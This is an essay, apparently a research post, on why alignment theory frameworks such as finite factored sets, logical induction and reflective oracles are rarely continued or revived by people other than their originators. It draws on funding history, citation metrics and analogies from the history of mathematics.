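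Magdalena Wache published a fuller introduction, *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, in December 2022, using diagrams to explain the definitions and the inference between two binary variables. In one stored copy of the LessWrong index *Finite Factored Sets*, her post has 189 points and Garrabrant's original introduction has 157. Votes measure popularity, not understanding, but an explanation rarely gets more attention than the work it explains. Wache later wrote two posts about translating factored sets into Bayes nets, the kind of graph Pearl's theory uses.

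In December 2024, Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell published *Factored space models*, which presents a version of the framework for researchers who study causality. Eisenstat had already commented on the 2021 paper.

The paper's main example is an image. Its pixels are the raw data, but the causes that interest people are things like the positions of objects, which can be calculated from the pixels. A causal graph that includes both has the same problem as in the example of the two temperatures and the pond. A factored space can contain both because it treats every variable as a function of the same underlying factors. The paper calls orthogonality "structural independence", and its main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

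This is essentially the fundamental theorem from 2021. The paper puts it in more familiar mathematical language, close to that of Mayer's thesis, and presents it as a generalization of the classical result about d-separation. The argument is no longer tied to alignment, so a researcher in statistics or machine learning could use it without first learning about embedded agents. Dell's university still listed the work as a preprint in April 2026.

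There is little sign so far that anyone has built on it. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists it, but a listing isn't a new result. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* is closely related but appeared two days earlier. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* tag includes at least one newer post, "Pythia" by plex, but the tag shows only that somebody considered the post relevant.

### Why other people could take part

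Good explanations clearly helped, though it is hard to say how much. Mayer summarized his thesis about seven months after Wache's introduction, but he may have started work before it appeared. The effect on Wache is easier to see, since she began by explaining other people's theorems and was a coauthor two years later. Writing an exposition forces the writer to fill in whatever the original left out, which is good preparation for research.

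Contact with Garrabrant also mattered. Filan had interviewed him at length for AXRP, Eisenstat had worked with him at MIRI for years, and Garrabrant is listed as an author on the 2024 paper. None of the main results is known to have come from someone without such contact, although *Countably Factored Spaces* might be an exception. Mayer's thesis comes closest to independent work. It solved one of Garrabrant's problems, replaced his notation and then took up Mayer's own questions.

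The role of money is less visible. Mayer's first major results were part of a degree, so a university gave him a reason to spend months on the subject, and he didn't need a funder who believed in agent foundations. A well-defined open problem suits both students and outsiders because they can tell when it is finished. But that arrangement lasts only as long as the degree, and fast inference, the problem Mayer planned to work on next, is still open.

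By late 2024, the framework's bus factor for knowledge was at least two. If Garrabrant had stopped, Mayer could have kept proving theorems about it, as he had already done alone. The bus factor for judging how it applies to agents was probably still one.

All this work continued the program rather than reviving it. No gap between posts or papers lasted as long as a year, the architect took part throughout, and the 2024 paper appeared about five months after he left MIRI. Factored space models are better described as a new version of finite factored sets than as a replacement, because the two share an architect and a central theorem. No known result has extended the framework since the 2024 paper, but it is too early to call it dormant.

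## Why so few people continue another researcher's framework

Matthias Mayer took up finite factored sets and solved some of the problems Garrabrant had left open. Nobody has done as much for logical induction or Cartesian frames, although Garrabrant listed open problems for both. Four explanations are plausible. The papers may leave out know-how that a successor needs. Alignment researchers may prefer to work on their own ideas. The frameworks may not have been worth continuing. Or perhaps nobody offered a successor a salary or academic credit. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about who continues a framework and when.

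### Know-how missing from the papers

The tacit knowledge explanation has three premises. Choosing the next problem and recognizing a good answer take judgement that a framework's architect can't fully write down. Other people acquire that judgement mainly by working with the architect. Few people have worked with any one architect long enough to acquire it.

The sociologist Harry Collins provided the best-known evidence for the second premise in the 1970s. He followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser and found that none succeeded using written sources alone. The successful teams had all been in contact with someone who had built one. People building a laser can at least tell whether it works. A researcher who picks the wrong problem in agent foundations may not find out for years, so learning to choose problems well should be even harder to do alone.

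In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston described how researchers abandoned the study of foliations after he took it up as a graduate student. A foliation divides a space into thin layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. Thurston quickly proved several major theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and Thurston soon moved on too.

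William Thurston thought foliation theory still had good problems when other mathematicians left it. He put part of the blame for their leaving on his papers, which recorded his conclusions but not the background he had used to reach them. They also contained cryptic remarks, such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also assumed his colleagues wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for proving theorems.

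Thurston worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces and hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists then considered an obscure specialty. He wrote notes for a graduate course and mailed them to about 1,200 people every couple of months. Readers told him their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he found he could explain some parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. The reverse was true of other parts, and nobody there could have followed some parts in under an hour.

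Thurston concentrated on teaching the background to his subject and was slow to publish proofs of theorems he could already prove, which left other people room to find their own. By 1994 the subject was thriving. He concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof. He also thought that a founder has to stop thinking hard about a research direction in order to hand it over. Garrabrant also stepped back from his own framework, Cartesian frames, but before other people had had much time to learn it.

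*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) concludes from the foliations episode that mathematicians choose problems when they are confident of a "contact of minds" with an audience. Thurston wrote in 2010 that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians" (quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019).

But Thurston had a stake in the argument, because he was replying to the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn (1994) accepted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but thought he had steered the discussion away from the need for proofs in the written record. In *As Thurston Says*,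 Hanna and Larvor (2020) object to drawing any general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, because mathematicians disagree about their own practice and change their minds.

Thurston's essay also contains a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge matters as much for Garrabrant's frameworks. He was writing about geometry, where it is hard to put on paper how people think. He suspected that in more algebraic fields, documents come much closer to "carrying the life of the field". Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are closer to algebra, and several people learned them largely from the posts and papers. A lack of tacit knowledge also can't explain why people who had it stopped working on a framework. Garrabrant's four coauthors on *Logical Induction* knew the framework as well as anyone, and another 13 people had discussed it with them, but none of these 17 has published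 a theorem that clearly extends it.

### Researchers with visions of their own

Nate Soares, one of those four coauthors, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, every talented newcomer with the drive to lead research pursued a new direction. He saw almost no overlap between the programs of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. Soares had tried several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction, and all of them had failed.

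Soares's explanation was that the space of possible ideas is very large, and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Few people have a promising intuition about alignment, and two who do are unlikely to have the same one. A leader may find one or two people who think the way they do, as Kosoy did with Alex Appel, and good support might double the leader's speed. Soares considered this healthy and thought many sciences had started this way. But it worried him, because if every vision takes 30 years to work out, adding more visionaries doesn't produce a solution any sooner.

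One commenter replied that the time needed isn't fixed. Suppose each project has the same chance of succeeding every year, with an average wait of 30 years. The first of ten independent projects then succeeds after an average of 30/10 = 3 years, the same as if ten people working on one project made it go ten times faster. Another commenter noted that Soares's argument still holds if every project needs some minimum time. For example, if each needs 20 years of groundwork and then an average of ten more, the first of ten projects succeeds after an average of 20 + 10/10 = 21 years. The disagreement is about how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Even if exploring many directions is best for the field, each framework still ends up with very few people.

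Commenters suggested other causes. One thought the nature of the subject was mostly responsible, but partly blamed the culture of LessWrong, where inventing a new formalism is more fun and earns more "karma" (votes from readers), whereas academic journals make authors build on earlier work. Another suggested that Soares's attempts had failed because good researchers are rarely good managers. A third said that most people they talked to did have research intuitions, but believed they had to fit into someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid. If so, people were staying in existing programs for the money, and more of them would have left if they could.

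A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Soares and had seen similar rates of progress in other new fields. In that reader's account, the founders' ideas attract talented young people, who at first only add details. It often takes at least 20 or 30 years before a younger generation develops serious critiques or finds common ground between the founders.

Soares's list, though, consists of people known for leading their own programs, so it is no surprise that they did not join one another's. Someone like Mayer, who built on another person's framework, would not have made the list. Still, even a mild preference for one's own ideas, not shared by everyone, could leave a framework without a successor because the field is so small. *PSA*, a forum post by two people in AI safety, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI.

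### Frameworks that were not worth continuing

MIRI's leaders knew the agent foundations work well and had the money to continue it, but they parted ways with the team in 2024. A commenter on LessWrong argued from this that the work was not worth funding, adding that MIRI's judgement should carry some weight because it had been the first to fund alignment research.

Another commenter replied that MIRI was probably right about the work it had funded, but that this didn't discredit agent foundations in general. This person was optimistic about several other lines of theory, most of which, as far as they knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had not considered, such as singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn). The commenter also objected to relying on an organization's reputation instead of an argument about the research.

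MIRI said it let the team go because such work would probably take too long. Anyone who accepts the nine-year median forecast from MIRI's 2023 poll should drop a framework that needs 15 more years, even if it is certain to succeed. If the forecast were a decade too short, dropping it would be a mistake. The decision is weak evidence about the quality of the frameworks, which MIRI praised at the time.

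Soares was also pessimistic about work other than Garrabrant's. In another post, he reviewed a range of proposals from across the field and explained why he thought they neglected a central difficulty of alignment, although he saw some promise in a few. Because he was pessimistic about nearly every proposal, his criticism gives little help in telling a bad framework from a good one.

The foliations episode is another reason for caution. Mathematicians left that field believing Thurston would soon leave little to do there. He thought many approachable questions remained, and that neighboring fields would have advanced faster if people had stayed.

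The explanation fits Cartesian frames better, because Garrabrant criticized the framework itself. But he carried only some of its questions over to finite factored sets. To show that the rest were not worth pursuing, someone would have to work on them seriously and make no progress, and nobody is known to have tried.

### No salary and no credit

Learning someone else's framework and proving something new about it can take years. Most people can only spend that long if they are paid or if the work leads to a degree or an academic post. If successors were offered neither, that would explain why so few continued. Credit can be scarce even when money isn't, because the founder has usually proved the most important theorems already, and universities give little weight to forum posts when hiring.

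Abram Demski's research is a good test of this explanation because he lost his salary in 2024. Demski studies "tiling agents". For agents that can rewrite themselves or build successors, a set of properties tiles if any agent that has them would keep them through every such change it chose to make. Safety rules that don't tile are of limited use, because the system would remove them when it could. The broader question is when one agent can justifiably trust another.

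Trusting another agent is harder when you can't predict everything it will do, as with a more capable successor. People trust a chess program to win without knowing its moves, and Demski wants theorems about when this kind of trust is justified. Early work on tiling used formal logic, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. It implies that a formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. An agent whose successor reasons in the same system therefore can't prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true.

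Demski lost interest in the logical approach and now works with probabilities, which leads back to logical induction. Sam Eisenstat had a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, and Demski hoped to improve on it using unpublished research with Martín Soto. He also wanted to extend logical induction so that its traders could have values as well as beliefs. If he publishes such a result, it will count as a continuation of logical induction.

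MIRI had employed Demski full-time since 2017. After losing that job, he applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave him $10,000 at an early stage but then turned down his application. By December, the Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer. His supporters on Patreon gave him about $2,000 a month.

In *Understanding Trust*, a grant request he drafted for the funding site Manifund, Demski budgeted $144,000 a year: $124,800 in salary, at 60% of the hourly rate he thought he could earn elsewhere, and $19,200 for health insurance. He didn't post the request at first because a private donor had come forward. The two spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer roughly $100,000. Demski later reported that he had funding for 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he invited donations for 2027.

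While still looking for funding, Demski invited applicants in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) to work with him for ten hours a week through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, and noted that he was not being paid for it. According to an exchange in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the camp's organizers had raised barely enough for a budget version of the edition he was recruiting for, and had received no income for running the previous one.

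Hanna Gabor, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport joined Demski in early 2025. Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors of a paper, also called *Understanding Trust*, for ILIAD 2024, an alignment theory conference. Demski had drafted it before the project began, so the paper shows that they could improve his work but not that they could lead their own. The weekly meetings continued after the camp ended.

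A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, followed for ILIAD 2025. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action with effects known with certainty. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent assigns a probability to that risk. Demski called this an incremental improvement.

He also recorded most of the meetings so that others could learn how he thinks about the problem, the kind of knowledge papers tend to leave out. But he put off editing the videos because he dislikes listening to himself, and only two were online by January 2026.

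Demski has continued to work in public since then. He published the post "Coherent Care" in February 2026 and planned to mentor that summer through MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. His MATS project description still centers on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. No new tiling theorem by him or his mentees is known from 2026.

Other researchers still cite the older tiling papers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (October 2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, mentions them as work on trusting successors that an agent cannot fully simulate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) also cites the original 2013 tiling paper. The question is therefore still current, but the survey cites tiling only as background.

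Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He may have been right about his former colleagues, but other people were working on part of the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) continues the approach that Demski had given up. It cites the 2013 paper and presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

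The evidence partly supports lack of money as an explanation. Demski lost months of research time when he lost his salary, and a single donor was enough to keep the program going. While he had no salary, he could offer mentees only unpaid supervision, but the program still gained two coauthors. Demski also partly attributes the lack of interest in tiling to short timelines, since the results are still far from practical use. Garrabrant and Soares both moved on from logical induction while MIRI was paying them, so a salary was not enough to keep them working on it.

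Timaeus, a better-funded group, is continuing another person's framework by applying the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory to neural networks. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) traces its funding. Timaeus launched in October 2023 and soon received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which later turned Demski down. In 2025, it received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. In June 2026, it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This history fits the explanation that few people continue another researcher's framework because they lack funding, but singular learning theory also had an obvious use on existing AI models, which may be why funders paid for the work.

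### Does money come before attention?

If a lack of money keeps successors away, research on a topic should pick up after funding arrives. A dataset posted on LessWrong in 2026 offers some evidence. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organizations, sorted into 18 directions of alignment research. Each event has a source and a confidence rating. To measure attention, the compiler separately counted arXiv preprints by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

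Funding and paper counts were poorly matched, and neither consistently rose first. Grants for AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, began in 2021, before the number of papers rose. Governance funding also rose before publications did, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. In interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, with only about $1 million in recorded grants. Papers on training models from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 without any itemized grants, because AI companies had adopted the technique.

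To compare directions, the compiler divided each one's number of papers by the number its grants would predict:

ratio = papers ÷ (average papers per grant dollar × the direction's grant dollars)

Interpretability had the highest ratio, at about 37. But this compares totals over the whole period, so it can't show whether attention or money came first. The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as money. The compiler lists a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, but keeps investments separate from grants. With that sum included and the average unchanged, the ratio would fall from 37 to about 0.75, and money would appear slightly ahead of attention.

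Agent foundations was among the directions where funding outpaced papers, but this is weak evidence against the idea that a lack of money held it back, because arXiv searches undercount the research. Much of it appears on forums, as most of the work on Cartesian frames and finite factored sets did, and the term "agent foundations" is newer than the research. The dataset's compiler warns that the number of events reflects how thoroughly each period was searched, and that any account of causes is an interpretation. The dataset also doesn't break grants down by recipient, so it can't show whether money went to architects or to their potential successors.

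### What each explanation predicts for the three frameworks

| Explanation | Prediction | Logical induction | Cartesian frames | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | People close to the architect continue the work, and outsiders manage only well-defined problems | Fails: many people were close, but none clearly extended it | Too little work to tell | Mostly holds |
| Own visions | Able researchers leave for their own ideas | Holds | Holds for Garrabrant himself | Fails for Mayer and Wache |
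| Not worth continuing | Those who know it best find fault with it and drop it | Mostly fails: Demski still wants to build on it | Partly holds | Fails |
| No salary or credit | People continue where they can earn a salary, a degree or a publication | Mostly fails: Garrabrant and Soares moved on while on salary | Partly holds | Holds for Mayer's thesis |

None of the explanations fits all three frameworks. The explanation that researchers prefer their own visions fits logical induction and Cartesian frames best. *Logical Induction* had five authors, all of whom went on to other things, and Demski's 2023 theory with Oesterheld and Conitzer started from its own definition of rationality. Garrabrant also left his own frameworks, which Soares's argument doesn't require.

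Finite factored sets are the exception, and Thurston's account of credit may explain why. Garrabrant published precise problems for others to solve, so Mayer could earn a degree and recognition by solving one. He needed some understanding of the framework, but not Garrabrant's judgement about which questions matter for alignment. "Logical Induction" left less of this kind of credit to earn. It had already proved most of the desired properties, and the remaining questions, such as how a reasoner invents a new theory, were much less precise. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild also benefited from reworking Cartesian frames, since they got a paper for philosophers out of it.

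Three frameworks and one architect are too few to distinguish between several possible explanations, but new funding may help. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), by the funding site Manifund, describes funding for AI safety as growing so fast that grantmakers may struggle to spend it well. If salaries were the main obstacle, some of that money should produce new theorems about logical induction within a few years. If researchers mostly want to pursue their own visions, it will pay for new frameworks instead.

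## Whether dormant frameworks are revived

Researchers sometimes return to a framework years after everyone stopped working on it. Later results count as a revival only if they depend on the framework and the people who proved them knew they were using it.

New work on a framework is a revival only if it follows a gap; otherwise it is a continuation. Few frameworks in agent foundations are much more than ten years old, so four or five years without a paper is a long gap. As with a continuation, the new results must make no sense without the framework's definitions. The architect may take part in a revival, but the revival is then weak evidence that a framework can survive the loss of its architect.

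If the new authors didn't know about the old work, they rediscovered it. In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon worked out how to reconstruct the inside of an object from totals measured along straight lines through it. Four decades later, the physicist Allan Cormack needed this for X-ray images. He searched the literature and asked mathematicians, found nothing, and solved the problem himself. In his 1979 Nobel lecture, Cormack said that he didn't learn of Radon's solution for another 14 years.

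### What citation counts can detect

Researchers who study citations call a paper a sleeping beauty if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention. Early studies used arbitrary cutoffs to identify these papers, such as a minimum number of years with few citations. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the cutoffs with a single number, the beauty coefficient B.

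Let cₜ be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let m be the year in which it receives the most. A straight line from the first year's count to the peak has the height

ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t / m.

The coefficient adds up how far the citations fell short of this line, dividing each year's shortfall by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none:

B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t from 0 to m.

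Suppose a paper receives 1, 0, 0, 1 and 10 citations in its first five years. A straight line from the first year's count to the fifth year's rises by (10 − 1)/4 = 2.25 citations a year.

| Year t | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

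The total is B = 15.5. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when citations are farthest from the line, which is year 3 in this example. B is 0 for a paper whose citations rise steadily or peak in the year it appears. A physics paper from 1951 that attracted few citations until 1994 and peaked in 2000 has a B of 1,722.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for about 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences. Most had low values, but the distribution was continuous, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that anyone listing sleeping beauties therefore has to choose a cutoff.

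Many of the papers with the highest values became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline from their own. Physics, chemistry and mathematics produced such papers at higher rates than other fields. One of the top 15 is a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on what is now called principal component analysis, a way to summarize many measurements in a few numbers. It received few citations for more than a century. The 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen has one of the highest values in physics, so a famous author doesn't guarantee early attention. The top physics papers fall into a few topics, and papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories, which suggests that interest usually returns to a whole topic at once.

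A rise in citations doesn't prove that anyone has revived a framework. People who use principal component analysis can cite Pearson for the idea without reading his paper or proving anything new about it. Citations can also rise because a field has grown. If one paper in 100 mentions an old result, and the field grows from 100 papers a year to 1,000, the result goes from one citation a year to ten. That is enough to produce a high B, even though researchers are using the result as they did before.

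The coefficient can also be low for a real revival in a small field. Suppose nobody cites a paper in its first nine years, and in the tenth a single new paper extends its main theorem. Its B is only 4, much less than in the five-year example. A rediscovery like Cormack's doesn't affect B, because the new authors don't know about the earlier paper and so don't cite it. If only a few people have ever worked on a framework, someone has to read the later papers to tell whether it was revived.

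### Reflective oracles

An agent may try to predict another agent by simulating it. If the other agent is doing the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this problem. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

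The game of matching pennies shows why the random answers matter. Two players each show heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each player is a program that asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with probability greater than one half. Anna shows heads if the answer is yes, and Ben shows heads if it is no. If Anna were certain to show heads, Ben would show tails, so Anna would show tails, then Ben heads, then Anna heads again. The only consistent solution is for each to show heads with probability exactly one half. The programs contain no randomness of their own, so it comes from the oracle, which answers both questions at random. This solution is also the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

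The 2015 paper considered games played once. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, applied the idea to long series of moves. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem in 1993. They showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability to what the others will actually do. The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

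Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to that belief is a strategy of the same kind. But if the players consider possible every strategy that a computer can carry out, the best response is generally not among them, so a player who chose it would be doing something that the others had considered impossible.

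Leike and colleagues used the set of strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. This set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. They proved that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning a computer can approach its answers step by step, but with no way to determine how close it is. They also showed that reflective oracles can't be used to decide whether a program will ever stop, because their random answers remove too much information.

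The next paper on the problem was *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). It is dated September 2024 and appeared online in August 2025, eight or nine years after the previous paper. Its history of the problem lists no progress in between.

They returned partly because the 2016 paper, as Wyeth and colleagues write, did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem. It concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, and its players used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts on it for a while. Kalai and Lehrer's players instead always choose the best response to all their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues supplied a full solution by proving that such players come close to a Nash equilibrium in known repeated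 games. They also extended reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, and used them to answer a question other researchers raised in 2023 about agents that predict their own actions instead of planning.

These theorems all depend on reflective oracles, so the paper is a revival. But it could also be called a very late final version of the 2016 paper, since two of its four authors, Taylor and Jan Leike, also wrote that paper, and all four describe it as the conference version of the new one. The other two authors, Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, are experts in the theory of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Researchers had kept working on that theory throughout the gap, so the skills needed to understand the 2016 paper had survived outside agent foundations.

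Later in 2025, a separate group published "Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence", which is about agents that predict their own actions together with everything else in their environment. One author said that Demski and Garrabrant had been a strong inspiration, along with Kalai and Lehrer, Leike's work on reflective oracles, and the group's own experiments. The group had largely finished its work before Wyeth's paper appeared and did not know about it. According to Wyeth, both groups had the idea of applying a grain of truth to a joint distribution over an agent's actions and observations.

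This group already knew about reflective oracles, so it did not rediscover them. Part of its paper studies agents that use them, and that part is better evidence than Wyeth's paper that outsiders can revive a framework from its publications alone. The group took from Demski and Garrabrant the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Wyeth described one of the group's constructions as about halfway between his own approach and logical induction, which makes it one of the closest recent relatives of logical induction but not a revival of it.

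### A theorem about programs that cooperate

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's source code. The simplest way for them to cooperate is for each to check that the other is an exact copy of itself, but then one extra space in the code prevents cooperation. A program called FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one.

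Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which had been an obstacle for Demski's work on trust. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it can then also prove P. The two FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

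This version of FairBot may search forever. A real program has to stop, for example after checking every proof of up to k symbols, and the ordinary theorem doesn't specify how long the proof of P is. Critch (2016) proved a version for limited searches. His theorem gives one general proof that two FairBots with the limit k cooperate whenever k is large enough. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number into the proof, and even a million has just seven digits, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. In a blog post, *osgt is weird*, Critch used the example to argue that this kind of game theory needed much more research before people built many agents able to read and write code.

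The theorem appeared in a logic journal in 2019. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a paper in 2022 with ten open problems about such programs. In July 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine was preparing a survey to interest other mathematicians in AI safety. Levine reports in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that he had the AI model Claude Fable write about 200 pages of open problems in one night. He then asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the problems were really open, precisely stated and relevant. While checking a problem about the length of Löb-style proofs, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair.

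Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on July 28, 2026. Levine doesn't describe the gap, but he writes that anyone applying the theorem must now establish "internal domination". This probably means the proof system itself must be able to prove that one limit eventually exceeds another, and it isn't enough for this to be true.

In *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized this kind of game theory in Lean. They wrote nine programs and proved what happens in all 45 pairings, including each program against itself. An automated system then re-proved 40 of the 45 results without help. They found many cooperative equilibria in the game of choosing which program to send, although the prisoner's dilemma itself has none. According to Levine, the same project proved a version of Critch's theorem, but in a proof system designed for the purpose.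 Levine lists how large k must be before two FairBots cooperate in standard systems as an open problem.

This case is closer to a repair and a continuation than to a revival. Critch's theorem was corrected ten years after its first version, but the 2022 paper came out in between, and the four years after that paper are a borderline case of dormancy. The repair still matters for dormant frameworks because, although a correct theorem needs no upkeep, someone has to check that it is correct. The gap in this proof remained through journal publication and seven years in print.

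Critch's help was quick and took little of his time. The repair also needed a careful reader, and Sol filled that role during a routine check of someone else's list. Fable had also done part of an architect's job by proposing which problems to solve next. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will consider those problems worth their time.

### How invariant theory came back

Mathematics has older examples in which nobody could ask the architect for help. Invariant theory was a major subject of nineteenth-century algebra. It studies expressions that stay the same when one changes coordinates. For example, replacing x with x + y in ax² + bxy + cy² changes the coefficients to a, 2a + b and a + b + c, but b² − 4ac keeps its value:

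(2a + b)² − 4a(a + b + c) = b² − 4ac.

The main question was whether a finite list of invariants is always enough to build all the others. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that it is for the classical cases, and in 1893 he published a second paper with more explicit methods. Mathematicians often said afterwards that he had killed the subject by solving its central problem.

The sociologist Charles Fisher disputed this in "The Death of a Mathematical Theory" (1966). People had continued to work on invariants after Hilbert, and many detailed questions remained open. Fisher put more weight on the specialists' failure to train successors who would make a career of the theory. In the terms used for alignment frameworks, Hilbert had completed the work on the theory's main question, but the wider agenda lost the people who could continue it.

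The revival had begun by the time Fisher's paper appeared. In *Geometric Invariant Theory* (1965), David Mumford used ideas from Hilbert's 1893 paper to build moduli spaces, in which each point represents one geometric object, such as a curve, regardless of the coordinates used to describe it. Some badly behaved objects have to be left out of such a space, and Mumford developed Hilbert's test for expressions whose invariants are all zero into a way to identify them.

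Mumford's book appeared seventy-two years after Hilbert's paper and twenty-two years after Hilbert's death in 1943, though other mathematicians, including Hermann Weyl, worked on invariants in between. Mumford needed the written proofs, the more general algebra that others had developed since, and a problem from his own field that the old theory could help solve. He did not need to share the nineteenth-century specialists' interests, and he did not take up most of their open problems.

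| Case | Gap | Who returned | What they needed | Did the architect help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles, Wyeth and colleagues | 8–9 years | Two newcomers and two of the 2016 authors | Expertise in a neighboring theory that was still active | Yes, as coauthors | Revival |
| Reflective oracles, "Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence" | About 9 years | A separate group | The published papers and a related problem of its own | Not as far as is known | Revival in part |
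| Bounded Löb theorem | 4 years since related work, 10 since the first version | A mathematician using AI models, and a team working in Lean | A careful check of the proof | Yes, he corrected the hypothesis | Repair and continuation |
| Hilbert's work on invariants | 72 years | Mumford | Newer algebra and a problem in geometry | No, he had died | Revival |
| Radon's reconstruction method | About 45 years | Cormack | A solution to a problem in X-ray imaging | No, he had died | Rediscovery |

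Mumford and Cormack were both outsiders with a problem to solve. Such a problem can replace the architect's judgement about what to do next, because the newcomer already knows what would count as a useful answer. A statistician who needed finite factored sets to analyze data might take them up in the same way. Such a user is harder to imagine for Garrabrant's definitions of observation and control, whose main purpose is to clarify what an agent is.

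### Attempts that leave no record

These cases can't show how often revivals succeed, because all are known for having produced something. Suppose 20 people each spend several months on a dormant framework, and only one proves a new theorem. The other 19 will probably publish nothing, so anyone who later searches the literature will find one attempt and one success, and may conclude that reviving a framework is easy. For the same reason, a lack of recent papers on a framework could mean that nobody has tried to revive it or that several people tried and gave up.

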